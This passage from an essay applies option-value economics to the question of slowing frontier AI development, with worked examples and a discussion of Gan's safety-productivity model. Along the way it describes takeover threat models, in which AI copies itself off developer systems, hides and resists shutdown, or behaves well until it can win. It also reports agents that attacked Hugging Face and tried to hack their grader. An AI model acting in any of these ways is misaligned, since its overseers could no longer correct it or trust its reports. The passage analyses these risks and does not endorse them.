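The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which helped persuade Amodei to call for pacing, was a serious failure, but people discovered what OpenAI's agents were doing and contained them. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect, since failures of today's systems are recoverable, at least the ones that have come to light.

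People can contain an AI system only while it lacks the power to stop them. A more capable system might copy itself to computers outside its developer's control before anyone noticed an attack, and a system trying to seize power would have reason to hide and to resist shutdown. Success in containing today's agents is therefore weak evidence that people could contain such systems.

Even a long run of contained incidents would not settle the matter. If each incident had a 14% chance of escaping control for good, twenty in a row would still be contained about 5% of the time, so a record that long could not confidently rule out a risk of that size. The calculation also assumes that future systems resemble past ones, which the two sides disagree about.

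### The chance of failure and the chance that it lasts

The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that AI can go seriously wrong, and also that people can recover when today's systems do. It helps to separate the chance that the AI transition fails badly, *f*, from the chance that such a failure is permanent, *q*. The chance of a permanent failure is then *f* × *q*.

Two people can both put the chance of permanent failure at 5%, one because they think failure is 50% likely but only 10% of failures would last, and the other because they think failure is only 10% likely but half of failures would last. They may still want different policies, because the first has more reason to invest in repair and the second in prevention. Christiano's estimate of roughly even odds of a takeover, if AI development takes the fastest and easiest course, gives the chance of one kind of failure. To conclude that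 the loss would be permanent, he also has to assume that people could not win back control.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how the kinds of failure combine. For simplicity, it assumes that at most one kind happens.

| Failure | Chance that it happens (*f*) | Chance that it is permanent if it happens (*q*) | Chance of permanent failure (*f* × *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
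| Seizure of power by a small group | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Any of these | 35% | About 33% | 11.5% |

Takeover is the least likely failure in this example but contributes the most permanent risk. If stronger institutions cut *q* to 5% for both a seizure of power and gradual disempowerment, the total permanent risk would fall by almost half, from 11.5% to 6%, with the risk from takeover unchanged. Recoverable failures still matter, and at 23.5% they were about twice as likely as permanent ones before this change. But they belong in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis and do not support the special caution that permanence is supposed to justify.

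Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting numbers here, because they have argued that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. *At a glance*, an index of their essays, describes the problem as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They are right that nobody can measure *q* for a kind of failure that has never happened, and a figure like 11.5% is falsely precise. But the first premise requires only that *q* is well above zero for some failure that could realistically happen, and a government that ignores the possibility because it cannot measure it is in practice treating *q* as zero.

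## Option value: the formal case for waiting

Even if some failures of the AI transition would be permanent, permanence alone does not justify waiting. If the odds of such a failure are the same next year, waiting until then only delays the benefits. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to develop wild land worked out what else must be true for waiting to make sense. Their reasoning applies to any step that people can take later but cannot undo.

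### The two-period model

The basic model comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper Claude Henry published the same year. In the version in *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989), a planner can develop a tract of wild land now, develop it later, or leave it alone. Development is irreversible. The planner doesn't know what developing or preserving the land will be worth in the future, but may find out between the first period and the second.

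The symbols below mostly follow Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, who writes the model so that it fits any irreversible act:

- *x*₁ is the choice in the first period, which is 1 for going ahead and 0 for holding back.
- *x*₂ is the choice in the second period. If *x*₁ is 1, *x*₂ must also be 1, because nobody can undo the act.
- *θ* is the fact that nobody knows at first, such as whether the land contains a valuable plant, or whether advanced AI would stay under human control.
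- *u*₁(*x*₁) is the value that society gets in the first period.
- *u*₂(*x*₁, *x*₂, *θ*) is the value that it gets afterwards, discounted to the present.
- E[...] is the average over the possible values of *θ*, weighted by how likely each one is.

Society can then follow one of four plans, with these expected values:

*A* (act now) = *u*₁(1) + E[*u*₂(1, 1, *θ*)]

*N* (never act) = *u*₁(0) + E[*u*₂(0, 0, *θ*)]

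*P* (postpone the decision and learn nothing) = *u*₁(0) + max{E[*u*₂(0, 0, *θ*)], E[*u*₂(0, 1, *θ*)]}

*L* (postpone the decision and learn *θ* before making it) = *u*₁(0) + E[max{*u*₂(0, 0, *θ*), *u*₂(0, 1, *θ*)}]

*P* and *L* differ only in whether society chooses before or after it learns *θ*. Under *P*, it has to pick the option that is better on average, while under *L* it can pick the one that is better given the actual *θ*. *L* can never be lower than *P*, because people who know *θ* can ignore it and do what they would have done without it. *L* is higher only if knowing *θ* would sometimes change their decision.

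The difference, *L* − *P*, is the quasi-option value, the part of the value of waiting that comes only from information gained before an irreversible decision. Acting now has no quasi-option value, because a discovery made after the land is developed can't undo the decision. A planner who ignores learning and compares *A* with *P* instead of *L* will therefore sometimes develop land that it would have been better to leave alone for now.

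Fisher and Hanemann illustrate this with a wild relative of maize discovered in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Unlike ordinary maize, it grows back every year, so breeders might turn it into a cheaper crop if its habitat survives. Using partly hypothetical figures, they put the expected future benefit of developing the habitat at $3.11 billion and that of preserving it at $0.76 billion, with only a 25% chance that preservation would yield any benefit. The quasi-option value still came to $328 million. The planner should therefore wait unless the first-period benefit of development exceeds that of preservation by at least that amount, even though development looks like the better long-run use of the land.

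### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that going ahead with the AI transition yields 100 with probability 0.8 and an irreversible −300 with probability 0.2. Going ahead now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, and never going ahead is worth 0. Waiting one period multiplies all payoffs by 0.95, so waiting, learning nothing and then taking the same gamble has an expected value of 19.

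Now suppose that during the wait a warning appears in a share *s* of the bad cases and in none of the good ones. If society sees the warning, it calls off the transition and gets 0. Otherwise it goes ahead. It keeps the expected gain of 80 from the good cases, but the expected loss from the bad ones falls from 60 to 60 × (1 − *s*). Waiting is therefore worth

*L* = 0.95 × (80 − 60 × (1 − *s*)) = 0.95 × (20 + 60*s*).

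The expected value of waiting is 76 if the warning catches every bad case and 19 if it catches none. Waiting is better than acting now if *s*, the share of bad cases the warning catches, is more than about 1.8%. If waiting reduces payoffs further, multiplying them by 0.7, the warning has to catch about 14% of the bad cases for waiting to be better.

| Share of bad cases that the warning catches (*s*) | Value of acting now | Value of waiting, payoffs × 0.95 | Value of waiting, payoffs × 0.7 |
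|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 19 | 14 |
| 1% | 20 | 19.6 | 14.4 |
| 10% | 20 | 24.7 | 18.2 |
| 50% | 20 | 47.5 | 35 |
| 100% | 20 | 76 | 56 |

The threshold is so low because delay costs very little here compared with what a warning could save. If *β* is the number that multiplies the payoffs and *D* is the expected loss from a bad outcome, which is 60 in this case, waiting wins when

*s* > (1 − *β*) × *A* / (*β* × *D*).

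False alarms raise the threshold. If the warning also appears in one in ten of the good cases, society calls off a tenth of its successes, so the warning has to appear in about 15% of the bad cases, instead of 1.8%, before waiting is worthwhile.

This reasoning is most useful for persuading optimists. Someone who thinks success and failure are equally likely would value going ahead now at 50 − 150 = −100, and doesn't need a theory of option value to refuse. Traeger makes the same point about a project with negative expected value. But an optimist who values the gamble at 20 has a good reason to take it and, under the model, also has a reason to delay it.

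Pessimists can still gain from waiting rather than giving up on AI for good, but only if the information is good enough to change their minds. With even odds, a perfect warning would make waiting worth 47.5, because society could then go ahead only in the good cases. A warning that caught only half of the bad cases would be worth nothing, because going ahead would still have a negative expected value when no warning appeared, so society would hold back either way.

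### Why permanence is not enough

We can also use the example to test how much irreversibility contributes on its own. Suppose society could instead undo a bad outcome at no cost as soon as it discovered it, and that the information is either perfect or absent.

| | Society learns which case it is in | Society learns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The act is irreversible | Act now: 20. Wait: 76 | Act now: 20. Wait: 19 |
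| Society can undo the act for free | Act now: 80. Wait: 76 | Act now: 20. Wait: 19 |

Of the four cases, waiting is better only in the one where the act is irreversible and society learns something in the meantime. If society learns nothing, waiting only delays the same gamble by one period, whether or not the loss is permanent. If society can undo the act, it should go ahead and learn along the way.

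In its discussion of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition for option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes that the option to postpone an investment has value only because the investor learns about future returns by waiting. That information is useless to someone who has already committed. An advocate of slowing AI who shows only that extinction is irreversible has therefore made half of the formal case, and still has to show that we would learn something useful by waiting.

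Waiting can also be worthwhile because the gamble itself may improve. Suppose that safety work during the delay cuts the chance of disaster from 20% to 19%, but nobody learns which case they are in. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × (81 − 57) = 22.8, which is more than 20. Economists call *P* − *A*, the value of postponing without learning minus the value of acting now, the pure postponement value. It is −1 in the original example and 2.8 here.

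The argument's third premise is that waiting brings knowledge or protection. Knowledge supports delay through the quasi-option value, and protection supports it through the pure postponement value, which isn't really an option value. Delay can be worthwhile if it makes a gamble safer, even when people could repair the damage.

### Two kinds of option value

Investment economists arrived at a similar idea from finance. A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price, and its owner often does better to hold it than to use it at once. In 1994, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this to firms. A firm that could build a factory holds something like a call option, and building the factory uses it up. The real option value is what the firm gains from being able to choose when to build, compared with having to build now or never:

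Real option value = max(*A*, *L*) − max(*A*, *N*)

This closely resembles the quasi-option value, and Fisher argued in 1997 that the two were formally equivalent. Paul Mensink and Till Requate showed in 2005 that they are not, and Traeger worked out the general relationship. Fisher's proof works only if waiting is at least as good as acting now even for someone who expects to learn nothing. The worked example doesn't meet that condition, because waiting without learning is worth 19 and acting now is worth 20.

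The quasi-option value in that example is 57*s*, so a perfect warning is worth 57 to a society that has decided to wait. Its real option value is 56, because that measure subtracts the 1 that society loses by waiting. If the warning catches only 1% of the bad cases, its quasi-option value is 0.57. That is less than the 1 lost by waiting, so waiting is not the better choice and the real option value is zero.

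Traeger describes the quasi-option value as the value of learning if one postpones, and the real option value as the net value of postponing if one will learn. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) had already distinguished the quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. A society that will act now regardless gains nothing from a later warning, but the quasi-option value can still be positive because it is calculated as if society had waited.

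Saying that slowing AI "has option value" in the quasi-option sense is a weak argument for delay, because the quasi-option value is never negative. The claim is almost always true, even when society ought to go ahead. Someone arguing for delay needs to show that the real option value is positive. Traeger also gives the test in terms of the quasi-option value. Acting now is best only if its advantage over never acting, *A* − *N*, is greater than the quasi-option value plus *P* − *N*, the value of being able to act later without learning anything. In the example, 20 must be greater than 57*s* + 19.

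Both concepts are simplest when the choice is all or nothing. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions change if the planner can develop part of the land, which is closer to what pacing would allow with AI. Economists have since found cases in which the prospect of learning weakens the case for caution.

### The bad news principle

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, used this reasoning to explain why business investment swings so sharply. He derived the rule that a firm should commit to an irreversible project only if delay costs more than the probability that the next period will reveal the project to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. In the worked example, the probability of a warning is 0.2*s*, and heeding it saves 300, or 285 after the delay. The product is 57*s*, compared with a delay cost of 1.

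The value of waiting to invest does not depend on the size of the possible gains. Under the bad news principle, given the current return, a firm's willingness to invest now depends only on how bad the bad news might be. *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) traces the principle to the version of Bernanke's paper published in 1983. It explains that a firm that invests now and a firm that waits for good news will both collect the profits that follow the good news. They differ only in what happens to them before it arrives, or if it never does. A regulation that reduces only very high profits may therefore not affect when firms invest. In an experiment described in *Investment under Uncertainty*, students and professional traders made choices broadly in line with the theory.

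The principle seems to undermine one of the main arguments for speed, which is that a successful AI transition would be very good. A society that waits and then goes ahead enjoys the same success.

However, the value of success can also affect how much is lost by delaying. If delay loses a fixed amount, such as a year of benefits worth 1, waiting is better once the warning catches about 1.7% of the bad cases, whether success is worth 100 or 10,000. If delay instead shrinks every payoff by 5%, raising the value of success from 100 to 10,000 raises the loss from 1 to 397. Waiting would then be worse even with a perfect warning, which would save only 57. Opponents of slowing who rely on the value of success therefore need to explain why a delay would shrink the whole future rather than just remove a few years from its start.

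They also need to assume that society would respond to a warning by giving up. If researchers could fix the problem during the same delay, each disaster they discovered in advance would become a success worth 10,000. Waiting would then be the better choice again once the warning caught about 20% of the bad cases. A large prize strengthens the case for speed if people can learn only whether to stop, but it also raises the value of learning how to make AI safe.

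Bernanke also shows why two people who agree about the odds can disagree about waiting. He pictures an investor's evidence as an urn of marbles, white for favourable observations and black for unfavourable ones. The investor estimates the chance of success as the share of marbles that are white, and each period adds one marble to the urn.

Suppose two governments face the gamble in the worked example and both put the chance of success at 80%, but one has 4 white marbles and 1 black, while the other has 400 white and 100 black. With a prize of 100 and a loss of 300, going ahead is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 75%. One more black marble would lower the first government's estimate to about 67%, so it would call off the transition. Waiting to see the next marble is worth about 25 to it, compared with 20 for acting now. The same marble would lower the second government's estimate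 only to 79.8%. That government cannot learn enough in one period to change its decision, so it has no reason to wait for just one marble.

An AI transition has no close precedent, so most people probably have little evidence about it, and new evidence could noticeably change their estimates. That favours waiting as long as new evidence keeps arriving. Bernanke notes that uncertainty does not affect the decision to invest if it is unlikely to shrink soon.

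### When to stop waiting

Because Bernanke's rule applies anew in each period, it also implies that a delay should end. Suppose that each period of waiting reveals 10% of the undiscovered bad cases and again multiplies the payoffs by 0.95. Early on, waiting another period prevents more loss than it causes. But as people find more of the bad cases, fewer remain to be found, and the postponed gamble becomes more valuable.

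With the payoffs in the worked example, society should wait for eight periods and then go ahead if it has seen no warning. At the start, this plan is worth about 36, compared with 20 for acting at once. The wait would expose about 57% of the bad cases, but a society that had seen no warning by the end would still face a disaster risk of nearly 10%.

Many advocates of slowing would find that risk unacceptable, and the model supports a longer wait if they think delay reduces payoffs only slightly. If each period of delay multiplies payoffs by 0.999 instead of 0.95, society should wait for 42 periods, and the remaining risk falls to about 0.3%. How much risk a society should accept before it goes ahead therefore depends heavily on how much it thinks another year of delay would reduce payoffs. Hendrycks and colleagues' target of less than 0.001% per century makes sense in this model only if that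 reduction is extremely small or the loss is far larger than in the example.

### What the model assumes

Applying this model to AI requires at least four assumptions, and people dispute all of them:

- There is one decision-maker. The planner who holds back in the first period is the same planner who decides in the second. With AI, many companies and governments decide separately, and a rival may go ahead while others wait.
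- Waiting does no permanent harm. In the worked example, delay reduces the payoffs by 5% and does nothing else. Critics reply that people will die before new treatments arrive and that another catastrophe could strike in the meantime. If so, waiting is partly irreversible too, and the model doesn't favour it automatically.
- The choice stays available. Bernanke's investor faces a final period, after which the project is impossible or too expensive. If a pause in AI caused a lasting winter, as wolajacy fears, or left behind rules that nobody could repeal, that final period might come early. Opponents of regulation can therefore use option value for their own side. Even a 10% chance of losing the option during the delay would raise the threshold in the worked example from about 1.8% to 5.7%.
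- Information arrives unaided. Fisher and Hanemann call it "a very important assumption" that what the planner learns does not depend on developing the land. It suits their example, because botanists can study a wild plant without ploughing up its habitat. Bernanke similarly separates what an investor can discover by waiting from what nobody can discover until after the investment, and only the former is a reason to wait. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about the dangers of advanced AI without building it.

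## Whether waiting brings useful knowledge

People can learn some things about advanced AI without building it, either as time passes or through research on existing systems. They can learn other things only by building and using stronger systems.

| Source of knowledge | Example | What a pause in frontier development does |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Whether rivals keep to an agreement, or whether hidden faults appear in models already on sale | People find out before they go further |
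| Research | Why a current model cheats on tests, and which training methods stop it | Researchers can find out before anyone goes further, if they have the staff and computing power |
| Building and using stronger systems | Whether a safety method that works on today's models also works on a more capable one | Nobody finds out until the pause ends |

In the worked example from the previous section, going ahead at once is worth 20. If time alone would expose 1% of the bad cases, waiting is worth 19.6, so society should go ahead. If research during the wait would raise that share to 10%, waiting is worth 24.7, so society should wait.

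Researchers might learn much more by building a moderately stronger system. If this raised the share to 50%, waiting would be worth 47.5, provided the new system did not itself cause the disaster. If the chance that it does is *p*, the plan is worth (1 − *p*) × 47.5 − 300*p*, which is more than 24.7 only if *p* is below about 6.6%. Pacing can therefore be better than a pause when researchers would learn a lot from the next model and that model is unlikely to escape control.

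### When expecting to learn is a reason to do less now

People who are sure they will learn something may not have a reason to be more careful in the meantime. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) worked out when they do by comparing two planners with the same beliefs today, one of whom expects better information before making a second decision.

Let *x*₁ be the first decision, such as how much land to leave unpaved. Let *p* be the probabilities that the planner will assign to the possible states of the world after receiving the information, and let *J*(*x*₁, *p*) be the best expected value the planner can then achieve. Epstein's condition concerns the slope of *J*, which is how much value a little more *x*₁ would add:

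- If the slope is convex in *p*, the planner who expects to learn more chooses an *x*₁ at least as high as the other planner's.
- If the slope is concave in *p*, that planner chooses an *x*₁ no higher than the other's.
- If it is neither, the effect can go either way.

This is because better information spreads out a planner's later beliefs. A planner who starts at 50% will stay there after learning nothing, but will end up at 0% or 100% after learning everything. Spreading out the inputs of a convex function raises its average, so an extra unit of *x*₁ becomes more valuable.

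Unpaved land meets the convex condition. An extra unpaved acre is valuable if the planner later wants farms and adds nothing if the planner later wants roads, because the planner can pave it then. Expecting to learn more is therefore a reason to pave less now. Epstein also showed that better information never weakens the case for waiting when the choice is all or nothing, so the simple option-value model holds for an AI transition that happens in one irreversible step.

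The result can reverse when the first decision also affects later welfare directly. Epstein's example is a person who divides their wealth among three periods and will learn something about investment returns after the first. This prospect gives them a reason to save more, since they can't use the information on money they have already spent. It also gives them a reason to spend more now, since the information will make them better off later. The outcome depends on their relative risk aversion, *γ*. Someone with *γ* = 1 is indifferent to an even chance of doubling or halving their wealth. The prospect of learning makes the person save more if *γ* is below 1 and less if it is above 1.

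Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found the same threshold for a product whose accumulated use may turn out to be toxic. Better science favours early prevention only if

prudence > 2 × absolute risk aversion.

If *v* is the function that turns consumption into welfare, absolute risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′ and prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″. Prudence measures how strongly a riskier future motivates people to save. With constant relative risk aversion, the condition again becomes *γ* < 1. Very risk-averse societies may still want many precautions, but the expectation that scientists will learn more isn't a reason to add to them.

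Climate policy was the main test of these ideas. Several economists had argued that governments should cut emissions more now than they would if they expected to learn nothing, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere and scientists keep learning. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem could not support that conclusion. In the working-paper version, they also adapted an existing climate model and found that, for most parameter values, the prospect of learning justified smaller cuts now.

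Gollier and colleagues suggest one reason irreversibility can matter less here than people expect. Irreversible emissions restrict later choices only if people later want to emit less than zero. In most scenarios, they would cut emissions more sharply instead.

Expecting to learn more can also be a reason to delay an AI safety rule. Suppose a rule costs 4 if a government introduces it now and 6 if it waits, and there is a 30% chance that AI will do damage worth 30 without the rule. A government that expects to learn nothing should introduce the rule now, because 4 is less than both 6 and the expected damage of 9. But a government that will soon find out whether the rule is necessary should wait, because it will then pay 6 only 30% of the time, or 1.8 on average.

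That reasoning assumes the government finds out before the damage happens. If *k* is the chance that the damage comes first when the rule is necessary, waiting costs

0.3 × (30*k* + 6 × (1 − *k*)) = 1.8 + 7.2*k*,

which exceeds 4 once *k* is more than about 31%. Whether the prospect of learning favours restraint therefore depends on whether people could still act on what they learned. Someone who expects AI to spread through the economy over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, will think *k* is small. Someone who fears a takeover by a system that behaved well until it could win will think it is large.

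Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) think the exceptions have received too much attention. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, they argue that conditions like Gollier and colleagues' are sufficient but not necessary, so caution can still be right where those conditions fail. They consider the real exceptions "somewhat special" and probably unimportant in practice. Neither side's result applies directly to AI, but advocates of slowing AI cannot assume that the prospect of learning always favours holding back, particularly when the choice is how fast to go.

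### Learning by using AI

Epstein assumed that information arrives automatically with time. Economists who study AI have had to ask whether that is true of its harms.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can adopt a technology such as generative AI in many sectors. The technology could speed up productivity growth, but people may misuse it, and society learns about the risks over time. They find that the best path of adoption is gradual and typically convex, meaning slow at first and faster later. A slow start limits the damage if the technology turns out to be dangerous, and adoption can speed up if society learns that the risks are low.

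Acemoglu and Lensman find that if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress should lead to slower adoption. Faster progress increases the possible gains, but it also increases the damage that could occur before society knows how dangerous the technology is. They also find that firms that do not bear all the damage they cause adopt the technology inefficiently. A single rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough to correct this.

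The case for going slowly becomes weaker, and can reverse, if people discover AI's harms mainly by using it. A medical AI might have a fault that appears once in every 10,000 consultations. If doctors used it for 1,000 consultations a month, they would take ten months on average to see the fault, but at 100,000 a month they would take about three days. A regulator who held back adoption to learn about such a fault would mostly delay its discovery.

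These two positions differ on whether AI's harms come to light with time or with use. If they come to light with use, the case for speed is strongest when people can withdraw the system afterwards. A hospital that discovers a fault in its AI can stop using it, and the patients already harmed are a reason to start small but not to wait for years. If a system could take over, the first clear evidence of harm might come too late for anyone to withdraw it.

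Learning from the use of AI can be compatible with slowing its development. A country could let businesses use today's models widely, and learn from the faults they find, while it slowed the development of stronger ones. The need to learn from use is a reason not to slow frontier development only if the harms that matter most appear in stronger systems and people could survive their first appearance.

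### What researchers could do with an extra year

Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI partly because he now thinks researchers could use the extra time well. In his September essay, he writes that the question about a pause in 2023 was always what anyone would do with that time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or do much deceiving, cheating or hacking, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing gave them even a year or two more before models reach critical levels of capability.

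On this view, a pause in 2023 would have postponed the useful models along with the dangerous ones. Researchers would have reached the same point later, having learned little. A delay is most useful after models become worth studying and before they become too dangerous to study, and Amodei claims the world is now in that period.

A sceptic could use Amodei's comparison to argue that current models may themselves be like bacteria next to superintelligence, in which case researchers should keep building until they have something closer to it. Amodei's best answer is that some of the relevant behaviour has already appeared. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hack the system that graded them, and some sacrificed themselves for the group. Researchers can study why this happened without a stronger model, but they can't establish whether a remedy would still work on a system capable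 enough to see through it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that time spent on safety matters because developers can reduce AI's risks through how they train, inspect and restrain their models. He thinks the right choices can make those risks very small, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. In option-value terms, his argument relies more on using the time to make AI safer than on learning whether to go ahead.

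The next day, Eli Lifland (2026) replied on behalf of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that a year or two would not be enough. He thinks making the risk very small will take a slowdown of many years. He does not expect researchers to work out how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence in a year or two, even if the companies use AI to speed up the work, and he calls their plans for doing so "nebulous". The United States' lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks necessary, so he concludes that such a slowdown probably requires an international agreement.

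The measures under discussion would gain less time than either Amodei or Lifland wants. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. Lifland's median estimate is that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

### How productive safety research has to be

Amodei and Lifland disagree about safety productivity, which is how much safety research lowers the risk for a given amount of time and computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which nobody knows this number.

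In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among three uses: serving customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. More capable models are more dangerous, but safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, that protects against every later model. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate would be *λ*₀ without any safety knowledge, it is

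*λ* = *λ*₀ × e^(−*S*).

Each month, *S* grows by *a* × 0.0861 × *y*, where *a* is the unknown productivity and *y* depends on how much computing power goes to safety. With *a* = 1, which Gan calls the fitted value, and the usual 5% of computing power, *y* is 1 and a month of research reduces all later hazard by 8.3%. Because extra computing power has diminishing returns, moving all computing power into safety research, 20 times the usual share, makes *S* grow only 2.74 times as fast.

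Gan then considers a regulator who wants to promise that the hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no capability milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. The scenario starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan's calculation has four steps:

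1. Without safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492. (A hazard rate can exceed 1. At 2.82 a month, catastrophe would arrive after about 11 days on average.)
2. To reduce the hazard by a factor of 57, the company needs *S* to reach ln 57, or about 4.05.
3. With all of its computing power on safety research, *S* grows by at most 0.236 a month at the fitted productivity, so the company needs at least 17.2 months.
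4. It has only 30 months, which are the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. Productivity therefore has to be at least 17.2/30, or about 0.57, of the fitted value.

If productivity is below 0.57, no policy can keep both promises. Even 0.57 doesn't guarantee success, because the company also has to use some computing power to develop the final model. Gan's workable plan is to spend 12 months entirely on safety and then follow the full-speed development path a year late. By then the company has four times as much computing power, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the rest can go to safety.

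Both promises hold under this plan if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At exactly that productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed and the fitted productivity. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, customers would lose only 4.1% under a different version of the plan. Better evidence about safety research would therefore be valuable even before it made any model safer.

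These figures all rest on judgments rather than measurements. Gan takes the scenario's main inputs, including the 18 months and the 75%, from the AI Futures Project. The fitted productivity comes from the group's judgment that a system of outside safety assessments would cut the risk to about 40%, which Gan treats as the effect of a 12-month pause. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the danger from forecasters, who gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and from surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%. A lower starting risk would leave the 0.57 threshold unchanged only because Gan would tighten the ceiling in proportion.

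The model is still useful for seeing what Amodei and Lifland disagree about. If a company pauses for *δ* months at the start, continues its usual safety research and then resumes the original path, Gan's formula gives a total hazard of

*H* = 0.00235 × (1 − e^(−*mδ*))/*m* + 1.386 × e^(−*mδ*),

where *m* is the safety knowledge it gains each month. The first term is the danger from the existing model during the pause, and the second is the danger that remains afterwards. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). The table extends the calculation to longer pauses and lower productivity. It assumes that the full-speed risk is always 75% and that the company's computing power does not grow during the pause.

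| Length of pause | Risk at the fitted productivity | Risk at half that productivity | Risk if research teaches nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 year | 40% | 57% | 76% |
| 2 years | 18% | 41% | 76% |
| 4 years | 5% | 20% | 78% |

At the fitted productivity, Amodei and Lifland could both be right. A year or two would greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei says, but reducing it to 5% would take about four years, and few people would call even 5% very small. Part of their disagreement may therefore be about how much risk is acceptable. However, the table does not independently support Lifland, because the fitted productivity comes from his own organisation's judgments.

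If research produces no useful knowledge, waiting slightly increases the risk, because the existing model carries some danger and nobody gets better at controlling it. But Gan finds that if computing power is growing, a year-long pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 percentage points even with useless research, because the company would later pass through the dangerous levels of capability more quickly.

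### Whether early lessons stay useful

The figures above also assume that what researchers learn from today's models protects people fully against later ones. If half of that knowledge became obsolete as capability rose over the scenario, the fitted productivity would be too low for Gan's year of learning followed by a year-late repeat to keep both promises.

This is a milder form of Amodei's bacteria problem. Gan tests it by asking when a company should take a single 12-month pause and move its capability research budget into safety. If early knowledge keeps its value, the best time is at the start, and the pause cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. The start remains the best time even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period.

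Waiting for better models to study becomes worthwhile when research grows three times as productive and half of the early knowledge fades. The best time to pause is then about nine months into the 18-month period, but pausing then instead of immediately only lowers the risk from 30% to 27%. Knowledge gained later is more useful, but the company faces more danger before it has that knowledge.

Amodei's claim about 2023 is more extreme than anything in this comparison, because he thinks alignment research then would have taught people almost nothing. His claim and the model could both be right, since the model starts with systems far more capable than those of 2023. For people deciding now, the comparison suggests that having better models to study later is a fairly weak reason to delay a pause, unless they expect lessons from current models to become obsolete quickly.

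### Safety research done by AI

Much of the hope that a year or two will be enough depends on automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for it in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He thinks human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow, and that automation could help a lot. But he adds that even if AI systems did most or all of the work, the amount of time they had would still matter.

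Suppose a research programme would take people ten years. If AI could do four fifths of the work almost instantly, but people still had to do the rest, such as checking the results and deciding what to trust, the programme would take two years. If people had to do half the work, it would take five. Automation could therefore reduce Lifland's many years to Amodei's year or two only if people could safely leave most of the work to AI.

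Safety research done by an AI is hard to judge when the AI may have the fault it is studying. Christiano says current training encourages models to pursue high scores, and such a model might produce research that looks convincing but is wrong. This matters less where people can easily check a result, for example by rerunning a test, and most for questions such as whether a new training method would hold up in a system that can tell when people are testing it. Carlsmith therefore thinks learning to make automated researchers safe deserves particular effort.

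AI that speeds up safety research can also speed up capabilities research. If both become ten times faster, researchers do ten times as much safety work each month, but dangerous models also arrive in a tenth of the time, so the amount of safety work done before they arrive is unchanged. A slowdown would help by holding back capabilities while automated safety research continued. That would be difficult to enforce because, as Gan notes, regulators can detect large amounts of computing power more easily than they can tell safety research from capabilities research.

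Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research, automated or not, lowers the chance of catastrophe. The number of experiments an AI completes would be a poor substitute, because a thousand experiments on a weakness that stronger models don't share would add nothing to *S*. A better test would be to develop a safety method on one generation of models, apply it unchanged to the next, and measure how much of its effect remains. Researchers would have to build that next generation first, but they could start by comparing models that already exist.

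## Which costs of delay can be made up later

While researchers work on safety, people go without whatever advanced AI would have done for them. The second premise of the irreversibility argument is that humanity can mostly make up this loss later. Someone who judges outcomes over billions of years has little reason to doubt that. But a person who dies waiting for a cure cannot be compensated later, so for people alive today the premise is at best partly true.

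### The long-run future

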